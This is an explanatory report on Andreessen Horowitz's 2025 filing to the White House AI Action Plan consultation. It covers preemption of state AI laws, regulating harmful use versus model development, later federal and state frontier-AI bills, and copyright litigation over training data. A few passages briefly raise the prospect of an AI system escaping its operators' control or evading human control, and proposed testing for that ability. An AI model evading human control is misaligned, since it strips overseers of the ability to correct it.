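# Andreessen Horowitz's submission to the 2025 White House AI Action Plan consultation

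## The consultation, the firm and what it filed

In March 2025 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, sent the US government its recommendations on artificial intelligence policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had invited public comments on the "AI Action Plan" that the Trump administration was preparing. The firm wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to lead in regulating AI models. It wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI but leave model development largely alone, and it wanted public investment in computing resources and training. The White House published its plan that July.

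### How the consultation arose

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, giving his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan.

OSTP then issued a request for information, a formal call for public comments that the government may use or ignore. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), because NITRD, a coordinating office for federal computing research, collected the replies. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March, on any topic from chips and energy to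 intellectual property and export controls.

The notice let respondents choose their subjects, but it set the plan's aim, which was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". A respondent who favoured deregulation was therefore agreeing with an aim the government had already set. Every respondent also had to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse the submission's contents "without attribution".

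The law firm Mintz (2025) reported on 21 March that OSTP had received 8,755 comments, and news outlets carried the same figure. When OSTP published the comments on 24 April, NITRD put the number at 10,068, after removing duplicates and replies that did not address the request. The earlier count must have been incomplete, since the later one is higher even after these removals.

### The firm and its stake

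Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z, a venture capital firm, shortly after the 2008 financial crisis. Venture capital firms pool money from outside investors, buy shares in young companies, and profit if those companies grow and then go public or sell themselves to a larger one. By January 2026 a16z managed $90 billion, according to the Bloomberg article *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026). In a later federal filing, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a16z described itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Open-source developers release their models for anyone to download and run.

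The firm therefore had a direct financial interest in the plan. A policy that makes AI models cheaper or legally safer to build raises the value of the companies that build them, and of a16z's shares in those companies. In a July 2026 profile, the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence in government, counted more than 142 AI companies in the firm's portfolio, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Every other AI company that filed also had a financial interest in the plan, and having one does not make the firm's arguments wrong.

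### The three pillars

Jai Ramaswamy (the firm's chief legal and policy officer), Collin McCune (its chief lobbyist) and their colleague Matt Perault summarised the submission on the firm's website on 14 March. Their summary, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (2025), groups the requests under three "policy pillars".

The first is federal leadership of a national market in AI models. Andreessen Horowitz argues that this is a federal role because developers sell models across the whole country and the models affect commerce, national security and foreign relations. States would still police harmful conduct within their borders. The firm also argues that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January, showed that other countries could catch up if the United States did not put competitiveness first.

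The second pillar is to regulate harms rather than model development. The firm writes that the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. It would treat AI the same way, by enforcing existing law on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust, and filling gaps where they appear. Here the firm also asks the administration to clarify that copyright law permits developers to train models on protected works.

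The third pillar covers infrastructure and talent. It includes a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would give startups and researchers access to computing power, data and evaluation tools. The pillar also includes training programmes for workers and continued support for open-source models. "Infrastructure" is meant narrowly here, as a16z's published summary makes no requests about energy, whereas Amazon's filing concentrated on power generation and transmission lines.

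The pillars are linked by a claim about startups, which a16z calls "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the largest technology companies. The firm argues that burdensome rules protect incumbents, because complying with a complicated rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and some startups have no lawyer on staff. Ramaswamy and colleagues also assert that all the recent cutting-edge products in AI came from startups. Whether that is true depends on which companies count as startups. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies less than ten years old, but they were already so large that the Harvard study discussed below classed both as Big Tech.

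The point about compliance costs is fair, but it supports exempting small companies at least as well as it supports exempting everybody. The firm's own holdings matter here. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that a16z has stakes in OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX and has backed 10 of the 15 most valuable venture-funded private companies. According to them, Alex Bores, a New York legislator sponsoring an AI safety bill, asked the firm where to draw the line for a "small" developer. The firm suggested annual AI revenue of up to $50 billion, and Bores replied that this would exempt practically every company on Earth. If that account is right, the category a16z wanted to protect was much wider than small startups.

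### The other submissions

The most detailed comparison of the filings is *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper from June, the month before the plan came out. The researchers read 45 responses closely: sixteen from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and eleven from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

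They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 comments. The model identified the type of sender and assigned each comment up to two of six "worldviews", including "accelerationist", meaning a preference for speed and light regulation, and "safety advocate". It set aside 485 comments as vague, off-topic or unserious. That left 16 from Big Tech, 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included private individuals.

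Carvão and colleagues concluded that venture capital firms were "the most deregulatory faction" in the consultation. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because it comes from only four filings and they differ. The General Catalyst Institute, for example, opposed state rules but also set out plans for community colleges and close federal coordination with industry. The automated sorting adds no support, because the researchers instructed the model to put venture capital firms under Small Tech with every other smaller technology company. The researchers also contrast General Catalyst with a "purely deregulatory" framing in a16z's response, but that description is hard to reconcile with a16z's request for a public institute and workforce programmes.

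The sorting has weaknesses. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on a comment's worldview about 85% of the time, but both could be wrong when they agreed. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand and give no accuracy rate against human readers. They discarded a comment that called AI a "huckster scam", which suggests that the filter removed some real, if blunt, opposition. People also chose whether to write, so the responses may not be the representative snapshot of American opinion that the researchers call them.

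The study's page-by-page quotations are more useful than its categories for comparing specific requests. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The word does not appear in a16z's summary, but the first pillar suggests a similar position. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, a trade-press account, OpenAI and Google also wanted developers to remain free to train on copyrighted material. Meta argued at length for open models, while OpenAI said the country needed both open and closed ones. Microsoft and IBM opposed rigid mandates too, but they endorsed voluntary risk frameworks and documentation as a way to earn public trust. In its filing, a16z was more dismissive, warning against "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses".

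Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for nearly the opposite of the second pillar. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. It also wanted to keep the federal AI Safety Institute, tighten export controls on computing hardware, and restrict the export of certain model weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. Such testing requirements apply before anyone has misused a model. The two companies mainly disagree about whether the law should act only after harm has occurred. For fraud, a16z's approach works reasonably well, since a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim. It is much less convincing for the kind of harm Anthropic had in mind, which would be so large that no later penalty could make up for it.

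Members of the public wanted more regulation than almost any company did. The newsletter Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* used AI to summarise every response and found that most individual respondents were hostile to AI. Copyright was by far the most common subject, and thousands of people described current training practices as theft. Others wrote about lost jobs, environmental damage and safety, including the risk of human extinction. Carvão and colleagues describe a similar group of 463 comments that contained little detailed policy but much anger about the use of creative work. The respondents were self-selected, so these numbers are limited evidence of what Americans in general think, but they do show that a16z's position was a minority one in the consultation.

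### The plan and the firm's access to its authors

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed its introduction. The plan has 30 headings grouped under three pillars, which cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

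The AI Action Plan has limited legal force. Its signatories describe its contents as "policy recommendations" for the administration to carry out. The plan is not a statute, places no duty on any company and cannot displace a state law. Most of the recommended actions name a federal agency, which must act under powers it already holds; anything beyond those powers needs new legislation. The Treasury, for instance, can issue guidance on whether employers may reimburse AI training tax-free, because Congress has already written the relevant tax provision. Trump also issued three executive orders to accompany the plan, and those do bind federal agencies.

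Whether or not a16z's filing shaped any of this, the firm had access to the people who wrote the plan. Fortune (2025) named Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former a16z investor, as a producer of the document alongside Sacks. Krishnan had been a general partner at the firm for four years and stayed in the White House post until June 2026, according to a Revolving Door Project profile. The profile also lists Scott Kupor, a managing partner at a16z for more than 16 years, who now runs the federal personnel office, and Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow there, who served as acting chief AI officer at the health department. Andreessen sits on the president's council of science advisers and said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida residence, helping with appointments and policy.

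White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z was usually the first outside organisation they called about a proposal that might affect AI companies. One former White House official said the firm could in effect veto almost any such proposal. A White House spokesman responded that only Trump has a veto over policy, and McCune said much the same. The veto claim deserves caution because it comes from one unnamed person. The lobbying figures are firmer: the firm spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about double the previous year's total. But the episodes the reporters describe in most detail, including the firm's part in an executive order against state AI laws, date from late 2025, so they are weaker evidence about the months between March and July, when officials were writing the plan.

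This access makes the effect of the written submission harder to measure. A firm whose former partner is helping to draft a document does not need a comment letter to make its views known, and Krishnan may have held the same views anyway. The administration had also taken up the central Little Tech argument before a16z filed. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. Krishnan was in the American delegation, according to a separate Revolving Door Project profile, so the speech does not settle who persuaded whom.

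Readers also can't trace influence through credits, given the terms on which respondents wrote. Where the plan agrees with a16z on state regulation, it also agrees with OpenAI, Google and Meta. A request that only a16z made would be better evidence of influence. The competitiveness institute isn't a clear example, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Microsoft had both asked for investment in the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that already gives researchers access to computing power and data.

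## Federal rules for AI models, and a smaller role for the states

The first two pillars of a16z's submission depend on each other. The first is federal leadership on AI models, and the second is punishing harmful uses instead of regulating development. Together they would move authority over development from the states to the federal government, which would use it sparingly.

### The case for federal control

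Andreessen Horowitz justified its first request by calling the market for models "national in scope" and arguing that federal leadership would give developers "uniformity and certainty" (page 5, quoted by Carvão and colleagues). The legal basis is Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Laws that Congress passes under that power override conflicting state laws. Although the firm writes of leadership, a national rule can be uniform only if conflicting state rules give way, so the request amounts to preemption of state rules on models.

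Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had made the argument at greater length in February, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025). Perault gave the example of a messaging company that had to offer different products in Florida and California, so that a user's app changed at the state border. Perault argued that Congress should write any laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models, and that federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should lead in enforcing them. States would still enforce their own criminal, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection laws. Perault also mentioned a temporary moratorium on state regulation, which a bipartisan House task force had discussed, to give researchers time to gather evidence on the costs and benefits of AI and of regulating it.

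The messaging example shows why contradictory rules are expensive. It is less relevant to state laws that resemble each other, because a developer can use one published safety document in several states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes such a convergence, an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models, the most advanced ones, by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* instead points to the number of state AI bills, more than 1,000 in a single year. That figure overstates the burden, since a company has to comply only with the bills that become law.

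Another problem with the moratorium is that it is meant to produce evidence about regulation but would stop most of the experiments that could supply it. If Congress has passed no rules on model development and the states may not pass any, nobody in the United States can observe how such rules work.

### Harmful use and model development

The second request also predates the submission. In January 2025, Perault argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not dictate how to make hammers. The internet is the closer precedent, since lawmakers put no regulatory burdens on the technical protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who built on them still had to obey the law.

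The firm's claim about existing law is largely sound. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices generally prohibit conduct regardless of the tool used, so a company that uses AI to reject job applicants because of their race has no special defence. Perault conceded that enforcement might need more resources, including technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies, and accepted new laws that address risks supported by evidence.

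Perault objects that development rules classify models by "the math that is used to create them". He is probably criticizing computing thresholds, under which a law applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. To comply with such a law, a startup would have to pay legal costs and take engineers away from its product.

The historical argument is selective. Governments regulate how companies design cars, aircraft and medicines, often before anyone may sell them, because a dangerous product can do serious harm before a victim can sue. In his own February essay, Perault praised clinical trials for producing information that leads to healthier drugs, and companies must run those trials before they can sell a new drug. The disagreement is therefore about whether an advanced model is more like a hammer or a medicine, which the history of computing cannot settle.

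### One fraud under two kinds of rule

Suppose a scammer uses an AI model to imitate a young man's voice, calls the man's grandmother, claims to be in jail and persuades her to send $20,000.

Under a rule on use, prosecutors bring a case after the call has happened. They have to prove that the swindler deliberately deceived the grandmother to get her money. The AI model is evidence of how the swindler did it, but its design doesn't affect guilt. After a conviction, a court can imprison the swindler and order repayment. If a company marketed the voice tool deceptively, the FTC or a state attorney general could also bring a consumer protection case against it.

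Under a rule on development, the developer would have duties before anyone made a fraudulent call, and even if nobody ever used the model for fraud. It might have to test whether the model can imitate real people, record the results, add safeguards and report serious incidents to a regulator. A regulator could fine a developer that neglected these duties, but the swindler's liability would stay the same because, as a16z points out on pages 7 and 8 of its submission, compliance rules do not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud.

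Liability is only part of what the grandmother needs, because punishment depends on finding the swindler, who may be abroad and may have spent the money. A safeguard in the model could prevent some calls, although a determined swindler might switch to a model without one. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a federal bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves. It would prohibit digital impersonation with intent to defraud and provide for cooperation with foreign police, which addresses the weakest point in the use-based approach, the difficulty of catching swindlers abroad.

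The line between use and development is also harder to draw in court than in the firm's essays. Andreessen Horowitz later proposed that states keep the ability to hear tort claims, in which injured people sue for damages, and that judges in negligence cases consider whether a defendant had good-faith safeguards. If the grandmother sued the developer, a judge might have to examine how the developer built the model. True Ventures, another venture capital firm in the consultation, went further than Andreessen Horowitz and opposed making developers financially responsible for downstream harms.

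### Harms that punishment cannot reach

Fraud is a favourable example for a16z because it is common, the loss can be measured in money, and the threat of prison can deter the next offender. Critics of the use-based approach worry more about events such as an attack with an engineered pathogen. Somebody prepared to die in the attack has little reason to fear prison. Such events are also too rare for the legal system to learn from a long series of small cases, as it does with fraud. And if an AI system escaped its operators' control, there might be no human who intended the harm.

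a16z gave its fullest reply in December 2025 in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which makes nine proposals to Congress. Most extend the firm's earlier position, with more enforcement of existing law, extra protection for children and public investment. But the third suggests that a technical federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". a16z therefore accepts that the government should learn about some dangers before they harm anyone. The roadmap gives the office no power to delay a release, however, and doesn't explain what would happen if a model failed the tests.

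a16z is less persuasive on cyberattacks. The firm expects AI to let people with minimal technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, but it also argues that AI creates no additional net risk because it strengthens defenders too. That conclusion does not follow, because attackers can gain more than defenders from the same tool, for instance if a small water company repairs its software more slowly than attackers can find the flaws.

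In reply, the firm also proposes a limited form of transparency. Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposed that developers of base models, which other companies build on, publish a short fact sheet with each release. It could list the release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, location of the company's headquarters, terms of service and scores on standard benchmarks. A startup that adapts someone else's model would not have to make the same disclosures. The roadmap's version leaves out benchmark scores and exempts less powerful models.

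Perault defends such a short list partly on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and courts most readily accept commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Perault cited two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California disclosure laws, one on assessments of risks to children and one on social media companies' content policies. The objection is serious for a law that makes developers speculate about future dangers, but weaker for one that makes them report an incident that has already happened, because such a report is closer to plain fact. The sheet would help people choose a chatbot but would give a regulator almost no information about the risk of a biological attack.

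Another objection is that the two requests together would leave model development largely unregulated if federal law displaced state rules on development and put little in their place. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes this argument in *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, warning that weak federal standards can "effectively function as a moratorium". The roadmap answers part of the objection by asking Congress to expressly protect tort claims and state rules on AI use, and by accepting that Congress should regulate model development. But the only general duty it proposes for developers as builders of models is the fact sheet. If Congress enacted the roadmap and overrode state laws on development, people would probably lose more protection at that stage than they gained.

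### What the plan did

In July 2025 the White House chose two indirect methods of dealing with state AI rules, both well short of preemption, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, would work with agencies that have discretionary AI-related funds. Those agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money and limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. The administration also promised in the same passage to leave states free to pass "prudent" laws that do not hold innovation back too much.

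Both methods are weaker than preemption, which would make a conflicting state law unenforceable. A funding condition leaves the law in force, and the state can choose between the law and the money. A rich state may keep the law, especially if the grants are small. The condition also covers only discretionary funds and must be "consistent with applicable law", so an agency can't withhold money that Congress has told it to pay. The plan doesn't define "prudent", so a state can't know in advance which laws would make it lose funding. The FCC's evaluation would not override any state law by itself. To go further, the commission would have to show that a statute written for communications networks gives it power over AI rules, which is far from obvious.

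a16z wanted states to keep their power over harmful uses of AI, whereas the plan's test is whether a state law is burdensome. A state could therefore lose funds over a strict law on AI in hiring, even though that law regulates use. The administration also ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden and asked officials to seek changes to past FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". These steps are hard to reconcile with the second pillar, because if enforcement of existing consumer law is the main protection against AI harms, weakening it removes part of the reason for leaving developers alone.

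Besides punishing misuse, the administration directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. These risks include cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The administration also called for research into how models work internally and how people can control them. It proposed requiring research institutions that take federal money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, counted six areas in which the plan increased oversight. However, the evaluations of American models depended on companies' cooperation, whereas Anthropic had requested compulsory testing.

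Progress on these items was uneven a year later. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit covering the period to 27 August 2026, found that CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also found that CAISI and its British counterpart had published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The auditors could not tell from public records how agencies used the findings. They found no new government-wide system for enforcing the DNA-screening rule.

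### Congress, the courts and the states

The Senate had already rejected the most direct route, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, when it removed the proposal from a budget bill at the start of July 2025, three weeks before the plan came out. The National Law Review, a legal news site, called the plan's funding condition a "second bite at the apple". Supporters of a ban then considered adding one to the annual defence bill, according to AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*.

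In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied that review to federal grants. The Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force the following month to bring the cases. The order was more aggressive than the plan, but it cannot override state law either, so the department has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One possible argument, which Perault raised in February, is that states may not significantly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted.

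The order met resistance in both parties. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, opposing efforts to curtail state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would go ahead with consumer protections. The firm published its roadmap the week after Trump signed the order. The roadmap was more moderate than the campaign then under way against state laws, because it explicitly defended states' power over harmful uses.

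In March 2026, a year after a16z's submission, the administration went back to Congress and asked for a law setting a national standard that would override some state AI laws. The request was part of its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which also dealt with copyright. According to the Wilson Center, states would keep specified powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and their own procurement.

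The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, came closest to the division of labour a16z proposed between the federal government and the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. *US Federal*, by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that it spared state laws of general applicability and rules that apply after a model is deployed, but could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Unlike a16z's roadmap, the draft paired preemption with substantial federal duties, which Roll Call (2026) reported would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

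Even that exchange did not satisfy the critics. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written. Under Steinhauser's test, which is sensible, the more state protection a federal bill removes, the more it has to supply.

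On 23 July a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Several states have passed their own laws without waiting for federal rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according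 to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws regulate development in the way a16z opposed, but the companies they cover are not the startups without a lawyer that the firm described. New York's revenue threshold is $500 million, which excludes nearly every startup, though it is far below the $50 billion that Alex Bores says the firm suggested. The three laws are also similar, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork, but the complaint has some basis because their reporting deadlines differ.

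By December 2026 the leading proposals in Congress had moved further from the firm's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. None of the three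 is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

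## Copyright and the training of models

a16z wanted the government to clarify what existing copyright law means. It did not need Congress to override the states, because copyright is already federal law. To train a language model, a developer copies vast amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and runs it through the model until it predicts words well. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over that copying, and a16z asked the administration to take the developers' side.

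### The request

According to PYMNTS, Andreessen Horowitz asked the government to clarify that existing law permits training on copyrighted works, and to have the Justice Department file statements of interest in the pending lawsuits. In a statement of interest, the department gives its view of a case to which the government is not a party. The firm argued that training is fair use, which means copying that the law allows without permission, because it is transformative, takes "no more data than necessary" and carries "no risk" for sales of the copied works.

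The firm called access to training data "the most important factor in determining global AI leadership" and accused "legacy media companies" of waging war on it. It argued that an aggressive reading of copyright law puts American developers at a disadvantage against developers in countries with looser rules, such as China.

This request is hard to reconcile with the rest of the second pillar, which would enforce existing law against whoever causes harm and leave developers alone. In a training lawsuit the developer did the copying, so enforcing existing law means suing the developer. The firm's position is consistent only if training is already legal. The firm also had a financial interest, since it holds stakes in OpenAI and Meta, which are defendants in training lawsuits.

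Andreessen Horowitz had already made this argument to the US Copyright Office in October 2023. a16z (2023) said that training extracts facts and statistical patterns, which nobody can own, and that a model does not store the works it was trained on. It said investors had put billions of dollars into AI believing that the law allowed such training, and warned that liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of models. It also argued that licensing could not work. The most powerful models had been trained on billions of pieces of text, including blog posts and customer reviews whose owners nobody could realistically trace. Paying each owner more than a negligible sum would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only the largest companies could afford.

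The argument that copyright owners cannot be traced is strong for customer reviews but weak for novels and newspapers, whose publishers are easy to find. The argument based on investment is weaker. People who invested while the law was unsettled took a risk, and that gives a judge no reason to rule in their favour.

### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to weigh when a defendant claims fair use:

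1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (copying a factual work is easier to defend than copying a novel)
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, case by case. The three claims a16z wanted the government to make correspond to the purpose of the use, the amount of the work used and the effect on the work's market. None concerns the fourth factor, the nature of the work, which rarely decides a case.

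A use is "transformative" if it adds something with a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers most often cite the Google Books case as precedent. Google scanned entire books without permission to build a search engine that showed readers only short snippets, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use. Rights holders prefer the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph. The court held that a new meaning or message is not enough when the copy serves substantially the same commercial purpose as the original.

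### Whether training is transformative

Two federal judges in California accepted this claim in June 2025, three months after a16z filed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought over books used to train Claude, Judge William Alsup called the use "transformative—spectacularly so". Judge Vince Chhabria reached a similar view two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. The reasoning is that people read a novel for entertainment, while a model trained on it can translate a letter or edit an email.

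In February 2025, a month before a16z asked the government to declare training lawful, a trial judge found one instance of it unlawful in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, was a startup that built a search engine to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, which used thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to frame the memos' questions. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law.

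The Third Circuit appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, helping lawyers find the law, and had hoped to replace Westlaw.

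The ruling's reach is disputed. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative: it wrote nothing new. A chatbot that does thousands of unrelated jobs also differs much more from a newspaper than Ross did from Westlaw. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan expects the reasoning to apply to generative AI. Authors Alliance criticises the decision from the opposite side in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

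The claim that training is transformative therefore describes general-purpose models well, but not products that compete directly with the material they were trained on. Ross was also the kind of small company that a16z says it represents.

### How much data, and where it came from

Developers copy whole works, which normally counts against fair use. The California judges nevertheless accepted that copying entire books was reasonable for training, since a model cannot learn much from fragments. "No more than necessary" is still a hard standard to apply, because more text generally makes a better model, so a developer can nearly always say that it needed more books.

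The firm's claim also leaves out where the copies came from. Anthropic had bought and scanned many print books, but it had also downloaded millions from pirate websites to keep in a central library. Alsup treated training and the pirate library as separate uses and found that only the training was fair use, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training in that case. Chhabria was more lenient about sources and judged Meta's downloads from pirate sites in light of the training they were used for.

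The most expensive outcome so far depended on a question that a16z's three claims do not address. A government declaration that training is fair use would not have spared Anthropic that outcome, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use.

### Harm to the market

Andreessen Horowitz's claim that training poses "no risk" to the market for the original is the weakest of the three claims. Rights holders describe three kinds of harm, and the evidence differs for each.

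A model might reproduce a work and remove the need to buy it, but this seems to be rare. In its 2023 comments, a16z cited research that found memorisation rates of roughly 1% in models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. The expert works for the defendant, and the count misses close paraphrases, but the true number would have to be orders of magnitude higher to show that people use ChatGPT as a free newspaper archive.

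Owners might also lose the fees that developers would otherwise pay for training data. This argument is circular, because developers owe a fee only if training is not fair use. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected it for roughly that reason. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026) describes Thomson Reuters' argument in its own case that Ross had damaged an emerging market in training licences. Mills reads the appeals court's decision as ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That reading is much broader than the court's summary of its holding, which rests on direct competition for a similar purpose.

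The most contested harm is market dilution, in which people use a model to produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even though the model copies nobody's sentences. Chhabria thought this could defeat fair use in many cases, and wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that Meta still won because the plaintiffs gave him no evidence of market harm. Alsup dismissed the same theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing writers.

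Dilution is a new theory, and Chhabria appeared to acknowledge that no court had decided a case on it. But it describes a real economic risk, and authors in a later case can present the sales figures that the thirteen authors did not. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that in May 2025 the Copyright Office said some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not. That position fits the decisions so far better than a16z's general rule.

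### The rights holders' case

More than 400 actors, musicians, writers and directors, including Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, answered the AI companies in a letter to the same consultation. In the letter, which PYMNTS quotes, they addressed OpenAI and Google's position and argued that developers can negotiate licences as every other industry does. They also warned that weaker copyright would threaten 2.3 million American jobs and $229 billion in annual wages. Those figures cover the whole entertainment industry, and nobody has estimated that AI training would eliminate all of it.

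Whether licensing is workable depends on what a developer wants to license. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the court in the OpenAI litigation that robust markets in training licences already exist. The law professor Matthew Sag replied in the same case that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that many existing deals are made to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). Both can be right, because a developer can sign contracts with fifty large publishers but not with everyone who has posted a restaurant review. Requiring payment only for works with identifiable commercial owners would avoid most of the practical difficulty, although it would still favour developers with money.

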